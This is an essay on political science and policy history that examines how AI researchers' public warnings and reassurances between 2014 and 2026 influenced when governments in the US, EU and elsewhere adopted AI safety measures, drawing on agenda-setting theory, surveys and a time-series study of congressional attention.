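# How Researchers' Messages in the News Shaped the Timing of AI Safety Policy

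## How a scientist's public statement can change when a law is made

AI safety policy consists of the laws, official programmes and voluntary agreements through which governments try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It barely existed in 2014, but by 2026 the United States, Britain, the European Union and California all had some form of oversight, meaning any official check on AI developers, from testing institutes and reporting duties to licences and fines.

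Prominent AI scientists changed their public message over those years. At first they mostly offered reassurance, saying that the risks were small, distant or already handled. Later many of them issued warnings that the risks were serious and called for action. Some warned of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale through misuse or loss of human control. Governments became more active as the warnings multiplied, so the scientists may have caused the laws or sped them up. But governments act for many reasons, and a law that looks like a quick response to a headline may have been in preparation for years.

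### From the interview to the statute

Suppose a well-known computer scientist tells a newspaper that AI systems could soon help amateurs make biological weapons. Other journalists report on the interview. Readers notice it, including legislators and their staff, few of whom would have read the scientist's technical papers. A committee holds a hearing, or a minister asks civil servants for advice. Somebody then drafts a measure, which the legislature passes, rewrites or drops.

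A scientist's public statement can fail to lead to a law at any step, and the later steps depend on different people from the earlier ones. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Landry Signé, 2026) reviews research that separates an "agenda window", when a problem and a possible solution come together, from a "decision window", when politicians bargain over whether to adopt the resulting proposal. Vetoes and party numbers matter mostly in the decision window. A scientist could therefore do a lot to get a hearing held but have almost no effect on the vote that follows.

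Sometimes official interest leads to news coverage rather than the other way round. A committee that has already decided to hold a hearing will look for famous witnesses, whose statements then reach the evening news. Scientists also brief ministers in private, with no journalist involved. A scientist can also play more than one role. Signé describes "problem brokers", who try to make others see a condition as a public problem without proposing a remedy. A researcher who says that AI might become uncontrollable is acting as a problem broker. If the researcher then campaigns for a licensing agency, they become what political scientists call a policy entrepreneur.

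### Why news coverage matters: agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues, and not others, come to the attention of the public and of officials. In the classic test of the idea, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and coded the political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that served the town. The issues that journalists covered most prominently were very nearly the ones that voters called most important, with a correlation of 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw took their hypothesis from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought that the press often fails to tell people what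 to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlation could not rule out that journalists and voters were simply responding to the same events. They argued that the influence must have run from the news to the voters, because ordinary voters had hardly any other way of following a national campaign. This argument is reasonable for Chapel Hill but much weaker for a senator's office, whose staff can read technical reports, telephone the scientist and meet lobbyists. If officials and journalists both turn to AI in the same month, something else, such as a new product, may have prompted both. Researchers have therefore tried to measure directly what draws the attention of Congress to AI.

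### Kingdon's three streams and the policy window

Attention rarely produces a law by itself. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews with people in and around the US federal government to explain why governments take up an idea when they do. He described three streams that run more or less independently in a political system. In the problem stream, conditions compete for recognition as problems that government should solve. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and discard the unworkable ones. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the national mood, or what politicians take that mood to be.

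A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and political will coincide, so that a measure can pass. For example, oil-spill bills sat in the US Congress for fourteen years until the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law the next year. The spill made the problem urgent, and Congress had already worked on it for years. On Kingdon's account, a warning may be wasted if nobody has a workable proposal when it arrives.

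DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics find many applications of the multiple streams framework lacking in rigour, with key terms that change meaning from one study to the next. This weakness matters for any history of timing, because anyone who knows that a law passed in June can say afterwards that a policy window was open in June without explaining who or what opened it.

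### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden event that draws attention to an issue, such as a product launch or the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kingdon used the term loosely, for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest future harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at virtually the same time. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 easily fits Kingdon's usage, but it fits Birkland's definition only if people saw it as a sign of future harm. An open letter signed by famous scientists might also count as one of Kingdon's symbols.

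The narrower definition exists because dramatic events often lead to little change. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill, whose visible damage ended a deadlock, with the Three Mile Island accident, whose effects were hard to see, whose politics were already polarised, and which had less concrete results. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adds that school shootings in the United States capture attention but don't often change policy, partly because rival advocates quickly offer competing accounts of the problem. It also cites evidence that policy windows tend to open through experience accumulated over several events rather than through a single event.

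DeLeo and colleagues dispute commentators' description of COVID-19 as a focusing event. They argue that the pandemic was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, and that knowledge of it built up through indicators such as case counts. They concede that the distinction between focusing events and indicators is not sharp, since indicators that accumulate quickly enough can force an issue onto the agenda much as a disaster does. The same difficulty arises with AI, where a series of new models and test results can alarm officials even if no single one counts as a focusing event.

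### Issue frames, and what "AI safety" means

An issue frame is the aspect of an issue that people emphasize when they present it. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defined framing as choosing "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. In a survey he cites, most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

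Framing can change policy as well as survey answers. In *The Decline of the Death Penalty*, Baumgartner, Linn and Boydstun traced the spread of an "innocence frame" in American coverage of capital punishment, which focused on whether courts might execute the wrong person. The New York Times ran 30 stories on the death penalty in 1996 and 235 in 2000, most of the later ones highly critical. Juries imposed far fewer death sentences as the new frame spread. Framing had a strong effect even after the study controlled for the crime rate and the number of people freed from death row, which suggests that juries were not just reacting to real exonerations.

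"AI safety" is both a field of research and an issue frame. The frame presents AI as a technology that could do severe damage if someone uses it to mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, if it malfunctions, or if people lose control of it. Its remedies are tests before release, incident reports, security against theft and, in stricter versions, licences. They usually apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The AI ethics frame starts with how people are treated by systems that companies and public bodies already use, such as a hiring program that marks down women or a welfare system whose decisions nobody can explain. Its usual themes are privacy, transparency, fairness and human rights, and its remedies include bias audits and rights of appeal. The two frames overlap, and a single bill can contain both.

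If scientists warn of human extinction and a legislature then passes a law on biased hiring software, the warning may have helped draw attention to AI, but the law addresses a different concern. Officials can also turn some frames into measures more easily than others. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategy documents that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. The general statements paid striking attention to ethics, but the concrete proposals were mostly about research money, skilled workers, data and military advantage. In Kingdon's terms, the ethical problem was recognised but lacked a ready solution.

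### Four tests of influence

Baumgartner and colleagues could use statistics because American courts hand down death sentences every year. Major AI laws are few, and each came about in its own way. Political scientists study such cases through process tracing, which means closely examining evidence about the steps within a single case. *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) gives a useful standard for what that evidence must show. Under this standard, a campaign group is influential when it intentionally passes on information that changes negotiators' behaviour. The same standard can be applied to scientists. Four tests help to tell whether behaviour changed.

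1. The sequence test: the statement came first.
2. The citation test: officials quoted or cited the statement in an official text.
3. The testimony test: people who took part say that it mattered.
4. The calendar test: no process already under way explains the date.

Tests of whether a scientist's statement changed a law's timing differ in strength. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts them by whether passing is necessary for a causal claim, sufficient for it, both or neither. Passing a "hoop test" is necessary but not sufficient, so failing it rules the claim out but passing it does not prove the claim. Checking whether the statement came before the decision is a hoop test. The fair comparison is with the day officials committed to act, since nearly every warning comes before the final vote on some law.

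A citation is better evidence of influence, but it proves only that the drafters knew of the statement. They may have added it afterwards to lend authority to a decision they had made on other grounds. Testimony can also mislead, because ministers like to appear responsive to science and campaigners like to appear effective. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) treats such "attributed influence" as one of three ways of measuring influence, alongside process tracing and comparing the outcome with what a group wanted, and finds shortcomings in all three. Testimony is most convincing when it runs against the speaker's interest, as when an official admits to having had no plan to act until a letter from scientists appeared.

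The calendar test is the most useful for exposing coincidence, but it needs care. In a note added in 2019, Collier points to later work showing that rival explanations can both be true. A bill that had been in progress for two years may still have moved faster after a warning. If a claim fails the test, there is no longer a reason to credit the scientists with the date, but they may still have had an effect. Evidence that officials brought a deadline forward could make the claim credible again.

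### When a law passes and what it contains

An invented case shows how the tests can give different results. In March a country's parliament instructs the technology ministry to review the law on AI and to publish any bill it proposes by the following January. By September the ministry has a draft, but the cabinet has not yet approved it. In October a famous researcher warns in a front-page interview that frontier models could escape human control. The minister quotes the interview in a speech to parliament in November. In December the cabinet commits to legislating. The ministry publishes the bill in January, and parliament passes it in June.

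The interview fails the calendar test, because parliament had fixed the January date seven months before the researcher spoke, and the ministry already had a draft and kept to the date. Newspaper readers would see a warning followed eight months later by a law. The interview does pass the sequence test, since it came two months before the cabinet committed itself, and the minister's speech satisfies the citation test.

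If the September draft required companies only to publish reports on their models, and the January version also required outside testing before release, the interview may have changed what the law contains without changing when it was adopted. An effect on content is a difference in what a measure requires, whom it covers or how officials enforce it. An effect on timing is the difference between when a measure was adopted and when it would have been adopted without the statements in question. If a law passed in June and would otherwise have passed in December, the statements brought it forward by six months.

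The December date in that calculation is always an estimate, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the scientists had kept quiet. Official timetables and earlier drafts help in estimating it, as does comparing governments. A letter published on one day reaches London, Brussels, Washington and Sacramento at the same time, so if they act a year apart, something local must explain the gap.

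Acting quickly may also lead a government to pass whatever measure is readily available, when taking longer might have produced a stricter one. DeLeo and colleagues note that many policies adopted after disasters do little more than send extra money to existing institutions.

The effect of reassurance is harder to trace than that of a warning, because its most likely result is that a law doesn't pass, which leaves no date of passage. The tests still apply if there was a specific proposal for officials to drop. One can ask whether the reassurance came before officials dropped the proposal, whether they cited it when they did, and whether the proposal was already failing for lack of votes.

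## 2014 to 2016: famous outsiders warn and AI researchers reassure

AI researchers had worked out a reassuring message several years before the warnings became famous. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of prominent colleagues to consider AI's long-term effects. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The members who looked into these fears suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and directing attention to shorter-term problems.

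The panel met at Asilomar in California, partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and his co-chair Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, drew only a limited comparison between the two meetings. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a fast-moving technique, whereas AI researchers openly said their own progress was a little disappointing. Along with its reassurance, the panel asked for more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. About five years later, in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers". He said the main reason was that computers had at last begun to see and hear, but he found no consensus on how to respond.

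### The warnings that reached the news

In spring 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in The Independent, a British newspaper. Their starting point was the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist caught up in a runaway AI. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They argued that humanity would surely prepare if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, yet hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks of AI.

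The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the same year. In August, the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", national or international. He didn't say which agency should oversee AI or what it should check. Hawking then told the BBC, in an interview that The Conversation discussed, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

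In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, released a far milder open letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do" and mentioned "potential pitfalls", but did not ask for regulation. Hawking and Musk signed it, but so did many leaders of the field, including Horvitz and Selman, as well as the sitting president of AAAI and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

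Several news outlets nevertheless reported the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused them of lying and quoted Selman, who had contributed to the letter, as saying that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". The magazine then had to add an update because Musk had just pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial and had talked about scenarios from which civilisation would not recover. Readers could therefore have seen conflicting accounts of how alarming the letter was.

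### "Overpopulation on Mars"

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave a memorable reply in a February 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, and he didn't know how to work productively on something so far away. He was much more worried about jobs. Ng repeated the Mars comparison in March 2016, the day after a Google program won its first game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he didn't want to join a committee studying the question, though he had no objection to such committees.

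Only part of his argument is a forecast. Even if dangerous AI is distant, safety work is worth starting now if preparation takes a long time and somebody knows where to start. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made this case. Its two writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but still wanted work to begin because they thought safety would need several decades of research and coordination. The open letter's signatories thought there were concrete research directions to pursue at once.

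Other researchers worried about the warnings themselves. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015), Bengio complained of "fear-mongering" that he feared would confuse the public, put off investors and students, and perhaps even make researchers targets of violence. In the same article, LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, called human-level AI a difficult if not hopeless goal. These researchers had a professional interest in calm, since alarm could drive away funding and recruits, but nothing suggests that they were insincere. Bengio reversed his position in 2023, when he had much more to lose by doing so.

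Much of the commentary set celebrities against experts. In May 2015, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers and quoted people who were, including Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said the dystopian vision wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy". Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a list of leading researchers who had raised the risk themselves, such as Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The outsiders were more famous, and their warnings reached more people.

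### Etzioni's survey and the reply to it

Etzioni tried to settle the matter with data. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives to researchers with long records of achievement. The survey had one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty of them answered, a response rate of 41%, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

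| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of the 80 answers |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published these figures in MIT Technology Review that September, in an article arguing that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni had asked only about dates. Bostrom had asked highly cited researchers about the threat itself, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

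Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. He was worried all the same, so his answer counted as evidence for an opinion he rejected. Etzioni had treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell replied that by this reasoning people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey could show. A later Slate Star Codex post about a larger survey of researchers noted that those who expect advanced AI soon are only modestly more likely to think it dangerous. But Bostrom and Vincent Müller's survey was also weak evidence, because only about 31% of the people they approached answered, and researchers already interested in the long-term future may have been more likely to reply.

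### Stanford's hundred-year study

Horvitz continued the AAAI panel's work through a permanent study hosted by Stanford University, called AI100. He wrote in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the study had its roots in the panel. Every few years, it appoints a group of experts to assess the state of AI. The first group, 17 people led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, published its findings in September 2016. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists five of the 17, including Stone and Etzioni, as participants. At least four had signed the open letter.

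Stone, Brooks and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Few of the people who warned about AI had said the threat was imminent. The panel went further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell later singled out this line in his book *Human Compatible*, in a passage reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020). He found it surprising that AI researchers now doubted such machines were possible, since their field had been trying to build them.

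The panel also advised against regulating AI in general. Horvitz summarised its view in December 2016, in slides on the *One Hundred Year Study*, saying that such attempts "would be misguided" because AI isn't one thing and the risks differ from one industry to the next. The panel said governments would still need their own AI expertise to scrutinise the technology and write rules where necessary. This was sensible advice in 2016, when a self-driving car and a program that reads X-rays had little in common and nobody sold a general-purpose model that a general law could have covered.

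### How the reassurance reached the White House

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a working group and a series of workshops on AI. In June it asked the public for information and received 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI, reprinted some of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

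Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI. He blamed popular media and prominent people from other disciplines for the fear of it, and asked the government not to curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". Sven Koenig, on behalf of SIGAI, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote that most experts agreed that broad superhuman intelligence was "decades away and might never be realized". The US Chamber of Commerce and the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made similar arguments.

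Smith's submission did, however, ask the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering. It also asked the government to consider whether it should limit the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could keep control of them. This is closer to a proposal for oversight than anything in the passages MIRI reprinted from people who took superintelligence seriously. Bostrom's institute listed four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to build algorithms that don't resist interruption. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory, suggested public funding so that researchers could start on the long-term problem early.

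On 12 October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. In a cover letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. The council wrote that "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community" was that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". Its Committee on Technology agreed, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

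The footnote to the word "decades" doesn't support it well. It cites no survey, society or panel. It gives a range of expert opinion on when general AI will arrive, from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries from now. The rest warns against optimism, citing the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

Sixteen pages later, the council did cite a survey by Müller and Bostrom. Half of its respondents thought there was at least a 50% chance of human-level general AI by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with the cover letter's claim that it was very unlikely by 2036. The council described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain and noted that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss. Officials therefore knew about these doubts when they put the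 confident claim in the cover letter.

The professional societies could have influenced the council's sentence about the consensus, since they spoke first, but the council did not cite AAAI or SIGAI for it. Elsewhere, the council credited individual submissions, such as those of DeepMind and Human Rights Watch on autonomous weapons, and cited the AI100 study for the history of AI. The phrase "private-sector" also fits the societies badly, unless it just means people outside government. Officials had other ways of hearing the same view. Researchers at the workshops told them that there was "no clear path toward General AI", and Ed Felten, one of the two people who led the drafting group, was himself a computer scientist. The societies probably strengthened an opinion that was already common among the people involved.

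In his reply to Dafoe and Russell on 2 November, Etzioni wrote that the White House report had in turn somewhat eased his concern about how the media portrayed Bostrom's work.

### Did the reassurance delay anything?

The council wrote that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best preparation for extreme risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while paying for research on longer-term capabilities. If this is right, a mistaken forecast does very little harm, because a government that believed the warnings would have done the same things.

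The council did recommend some of those things. It said its subcommittee on machine learning should watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report to senior officials, and industry should keep the government informed of its progress, "including the likelihood of milestones being reached soon". It also said the government should prioritize basic and long-term AI research, and professional societies should help build a mature field of safety engineering. President Obama defended the same approach in an interview with *Wired* and saw "some prudence" in benchmarks that would show general intelligence coming, perhaps three or five decades ahead. MIRI, which had as much reason as anyone to be disappointed, called the result "very promising".

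Still, the argument depends on officials noticing the milestones in time and on the measures an extreme risk requires not taking long to prepare. Bostrom and Russell had disputed the second assumption from the start. The policies also differ more than the word "almost" implies. Governments that took catastrophic risk seriously in 2023 set up institutes to test models for dangerous abilities and required some developers to report on their largest models. A government worried only about privacy and biased software would have had little reason to do either, and seven years is surely within the medium term for officials who were forecasting twenty years ahead.

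Some of these measures were possible in 2016. The council asked companies to share news of their progress voluntarily, and Congress could have required it. Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, co-chaired the subcommittee. A small unit at his agency, which later housed the American testing institute, could have begun learning how to test AI systems. At one of the workshops, Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, had called extensive testing the best available protection against unintended results. A federal grant programme for AI safety would also have cost little compared with the $1.1 billion that the government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015.

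Other measures, such as a licensing agency for frontier models, would have had nothing to apply to in 2016. No company had a model that could explain to an amateur how to make a pathogen, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was still a year away. Nobody had drafted a licensing scheme either. Musk had mentioned regulatory oversight in one sentence, and the open letter had called for research, which is roughly what the council recommended. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was almost empty, so reassured officials had no specific proposal to drop.

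The change of government is another possible explanation for why so little followed. Donald Trump took office 100 days after the council published its recommendations, and his officials were free to ignore them, as they would have been with a much more alarming document. Reassurance probably did not postpone any statute, but it may well have deprived the United States of several years in which officials could have built up expertise in testing and a habit of requiring information from companies. That holds only if the next administration would have kept up the work.

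### The forecasts ten years on

None of the fellows Etzioni surveyed expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right, since no system met Bostrom's very demanding definition by March 2026. The White House forecast for general AI runs until 2036, and most of the fellows' answers can't be checked until 2041 or later.

Researchers' predictions were less accurate when they named specific things computers would find hard. In 2015 Selman told Popular Science that it was "much less clear" whether computers would ever be great programmers or great mathematicians, and that the barriers might be fundamental. By 2026 AI systems were writing much of the software at the companies that build them, and had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. Ng had noted that translation programs still translated much worse than people despite having read far more,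 and took this as a sign that human-level AI needed very different algorithms. Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy was sound in principle, but developers later built agents that work unsupervised for hours, because customers wanted them.

AI researchers' survey answers at the time were more cautious than the public statements. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing in Nautilus, cites a 2016 survey in which leading researchers on average gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Such a forecast can still include a sizeable chance that this happens early. Officials deciding whether to prepare need to know how large that chance is, and phrases like "decades away" leave it out.

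The council's list of milestones has held up better than its forecast. Researchers had told officials to watch for three: a single method that could replace many specialised ones; systems that could apply what they learned from one task to another, such as from translating English into Spanish to writing poetry in Russian; and a robot that could match a person at the full range of routine housework. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next word in a text, which could translate, answer questions and write verse without separate training for each. The first two milestones had thus appeared within about four years, under a different president, and more than two years before ChatGPT made most legislators aware of them. No robot had reached the third by late 2026.

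## 2017 to 2022: what moved lawmakers' attention to AI

After 2016 governments did much more work on AI. They wrote national strategies and ethics principles, and American state legislators introduced dozens of AI bills. Most of this work concerned economic growth, competition with China or harm from existing systems. Very little of it addressed the catastrophic risks that Hawking, Musk and Bostrom had described in 2014. Political scientists measured what lawmakers were responding to in these years. Their results give some idea of how much press coverage and expert advice could influence lawmakers before leading AI researchers began to issue warnings in 2023.

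### What American agencies wrote about

*Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) also counted how often each issue frame appeared in its 63 federal documents. Nearly every document mentioned innovation (59) and ethics (57), and 37 mentioned geopolitics, which often meant rivalry with China. Innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. The paper calls the official interest in ethics "partially superficial", and passages about ethics often had a commercial purpose. In 2020, for example, the Commerce Department worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". The problem that agencies raised most often was the danger of missing out on AI's benefits.

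Schiff also recorded which focusing events federal agencies mentioned, using a broader definition than Birkland's. Forty documents referred to an event such as a technical advance, a game-playing contest or a military development. Only ten referred to a protest, scandal or disaster, although newspapers had been reporting on biased facial recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars. Schiff counted experts' expressions of concern separately and found that those of Hawking and Musk, including their 2014 warnings, were "hardly present".

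Officials may have ignored the warnings, or they may have followed the White House's October 2016 advice that fears about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. Schiff suggests that scandals may have influenced legislators or the public while executive agencies preferred not to write about them. He coded all the documents himself, and a second reader might have sorted some passages differently.

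### Berlin and Brussels

Germany adopted a national AI strategy in autumn 2018. Researchers later coded 1,035 statements about AI made in the year before and the year after, from two national newspapers, debates in the federal parliament and a government consultation. People in all three settings discussed similar problems, mainly technology, commerce and education, but favoured different remedies. Newspapers gave most space to legal rules and self-regulation by companies. Members of parliament preferred public investment, information and education.

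Legal rules became more prominent in both parliament and the press after the strategy came out, and the researchers thought the strategy was the likely reason. If so, the government's decision shaped the news coverage, the reverse of the usual agenda-setting effect. The German figures don't measure how often anyone mentioned catastrophic risk, because the coders sorted every problem into ordinary fields of government such as health or labour, and would have had to file a warning about losing control of AI under a heading like technology.

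In Brussels, long-term dangers did get into an official draft. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and campaign groups to advise it. On 18 December 2018 it released their working text, *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), for public comment. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) summarised the draft's list of "critical concerns". Most involved things governments or companies could already do or would soon be able to do, such as identifying people without their consent, scoring citizens and building autonomous weapons. The list ended with longer-term concerns, including artificial consciousness and general AI that improves itself without supervision.

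The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments. In slides for the European Parliament that March, the philosopher Metzinger (2019), a member of the group, complained that the guidelines no longer contained any "non-negotiable Red Lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe would rule out whatever the benefits. He also called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". The group published its final version on 8 April. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) reported that it kept many of the draft's core elements. But AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reported that it dropped a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had described the danger of extremely intelligent systems. The final text has only a short passage on longer-term concerns.

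Ursula Pachl, a consumer advocate in the group, told AlgorithmWatch that industry members had wanted to play down the risks. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had drafted some text with Metzinger towards the end of the work, but none of it survived. He wrote about his disappointment in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019), and agreed with Metzinger's remarks about ethical whitewashing.

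All three witnesses lost the argument, so they had some reason to blame lobbyists. Members with no commercial interest may also have thought that self-improving AI was too speculative for guidelines that companies were supposed to apply immediately, and most of the AI researchers who spoke publicly in 2015 and 2016 would have agreed with them. Metzinger wrote in an op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, that he was not proud of the compromise but that it was still the best text on the subject in the world. The guidelines were voluntary, so cutting the section delayed no rule, but it meant that the Commission's own advisers gave it little on catastrophic risk two years before it proposed a law on AI.

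### Did newspaper coverage lead Congress?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared three weekly counts from January 2017 to December 2019 to find out what drew Congress's attention to AI. He collected 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned "artificial intelligence", and about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, which he used to represent the public. The congressional total is small, at fewer than three tweets per seat over the three years.

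Schiff also used keyword searches to sort the messages into innovation, ethics and competition frames. He treated "safety" as one theme within ethics and did not measure catastrophic risk separately. He notes in a footnote that a distinct "AI safety" frame became popular only later. The keyword method suits tweets better than newspaper articles, because one matching word was enough to put an article under a frame and a long article usually contains several. As a result, about two thirds of the Times articles counted as being about ethics, about two thirds as about competition with other countries, and 90% as about innovation.

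Weekly counts are awkward to compare. If both series rise over three years, they will seem related even if neither influenced the other. A busy week also tends to follow another busy week. Schiff dealt with this by using ARIMA, which stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. "Autoregressive" means that this week's figure can depend on last week's. "Integrated" means that the analyst works with the change from one week to the next, which removes a steady trend. "Moving average" means that part of last week's surprise can carry over into this week. For the effect of the Times on Congress, his model has this form:

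C(t) = b × T(t) + n(t)

n(t) − n(t−1) = e(t) + θ × e(t−1)

Here C(t) is the number of AI tweets by members of Congress in week t, T(t) is the number of Times articles in the same week, and n(t) is everything that the coverage does not account for. In the second line, n(t) is a new random surprise, e(t), plus a share θ of last week's surprise. The number of interest is b, the number of extra tweets that go with each extra article.

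Schiff reported the results for a rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series normally varies. If the weekly counts follow a bell curve, a week one standard deviation above the average is busier than about five weeks in six. The p-value in the last column is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

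| Possible influence | Extra messages a week | Usual weekly level | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public on Congress, all AI messages | 1.49 tweets | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Congress on public, all AI messages | 753 tweets | 31,322 | 2.4% | 0.002 |
| Times on Congress, all AI messages | 0.87 tweets | 6.66 | 13.1% | 0.024 |
| Congress on Times, all AI messages | 1.57 articles | 18.56 | 8.5% | 0.010 |
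| Times on Congress, innovation | 0.41 tweets | 2.28 | 18.0% | 0.012 |
| Times on Congress, ethics | 0.27 tweets | 1.98 | 13.6% | 0.079 |
| Times on Congress, competition | 0.03 tweets | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.736 |
| Public on Congress, ethics | 0.26 tweets | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |

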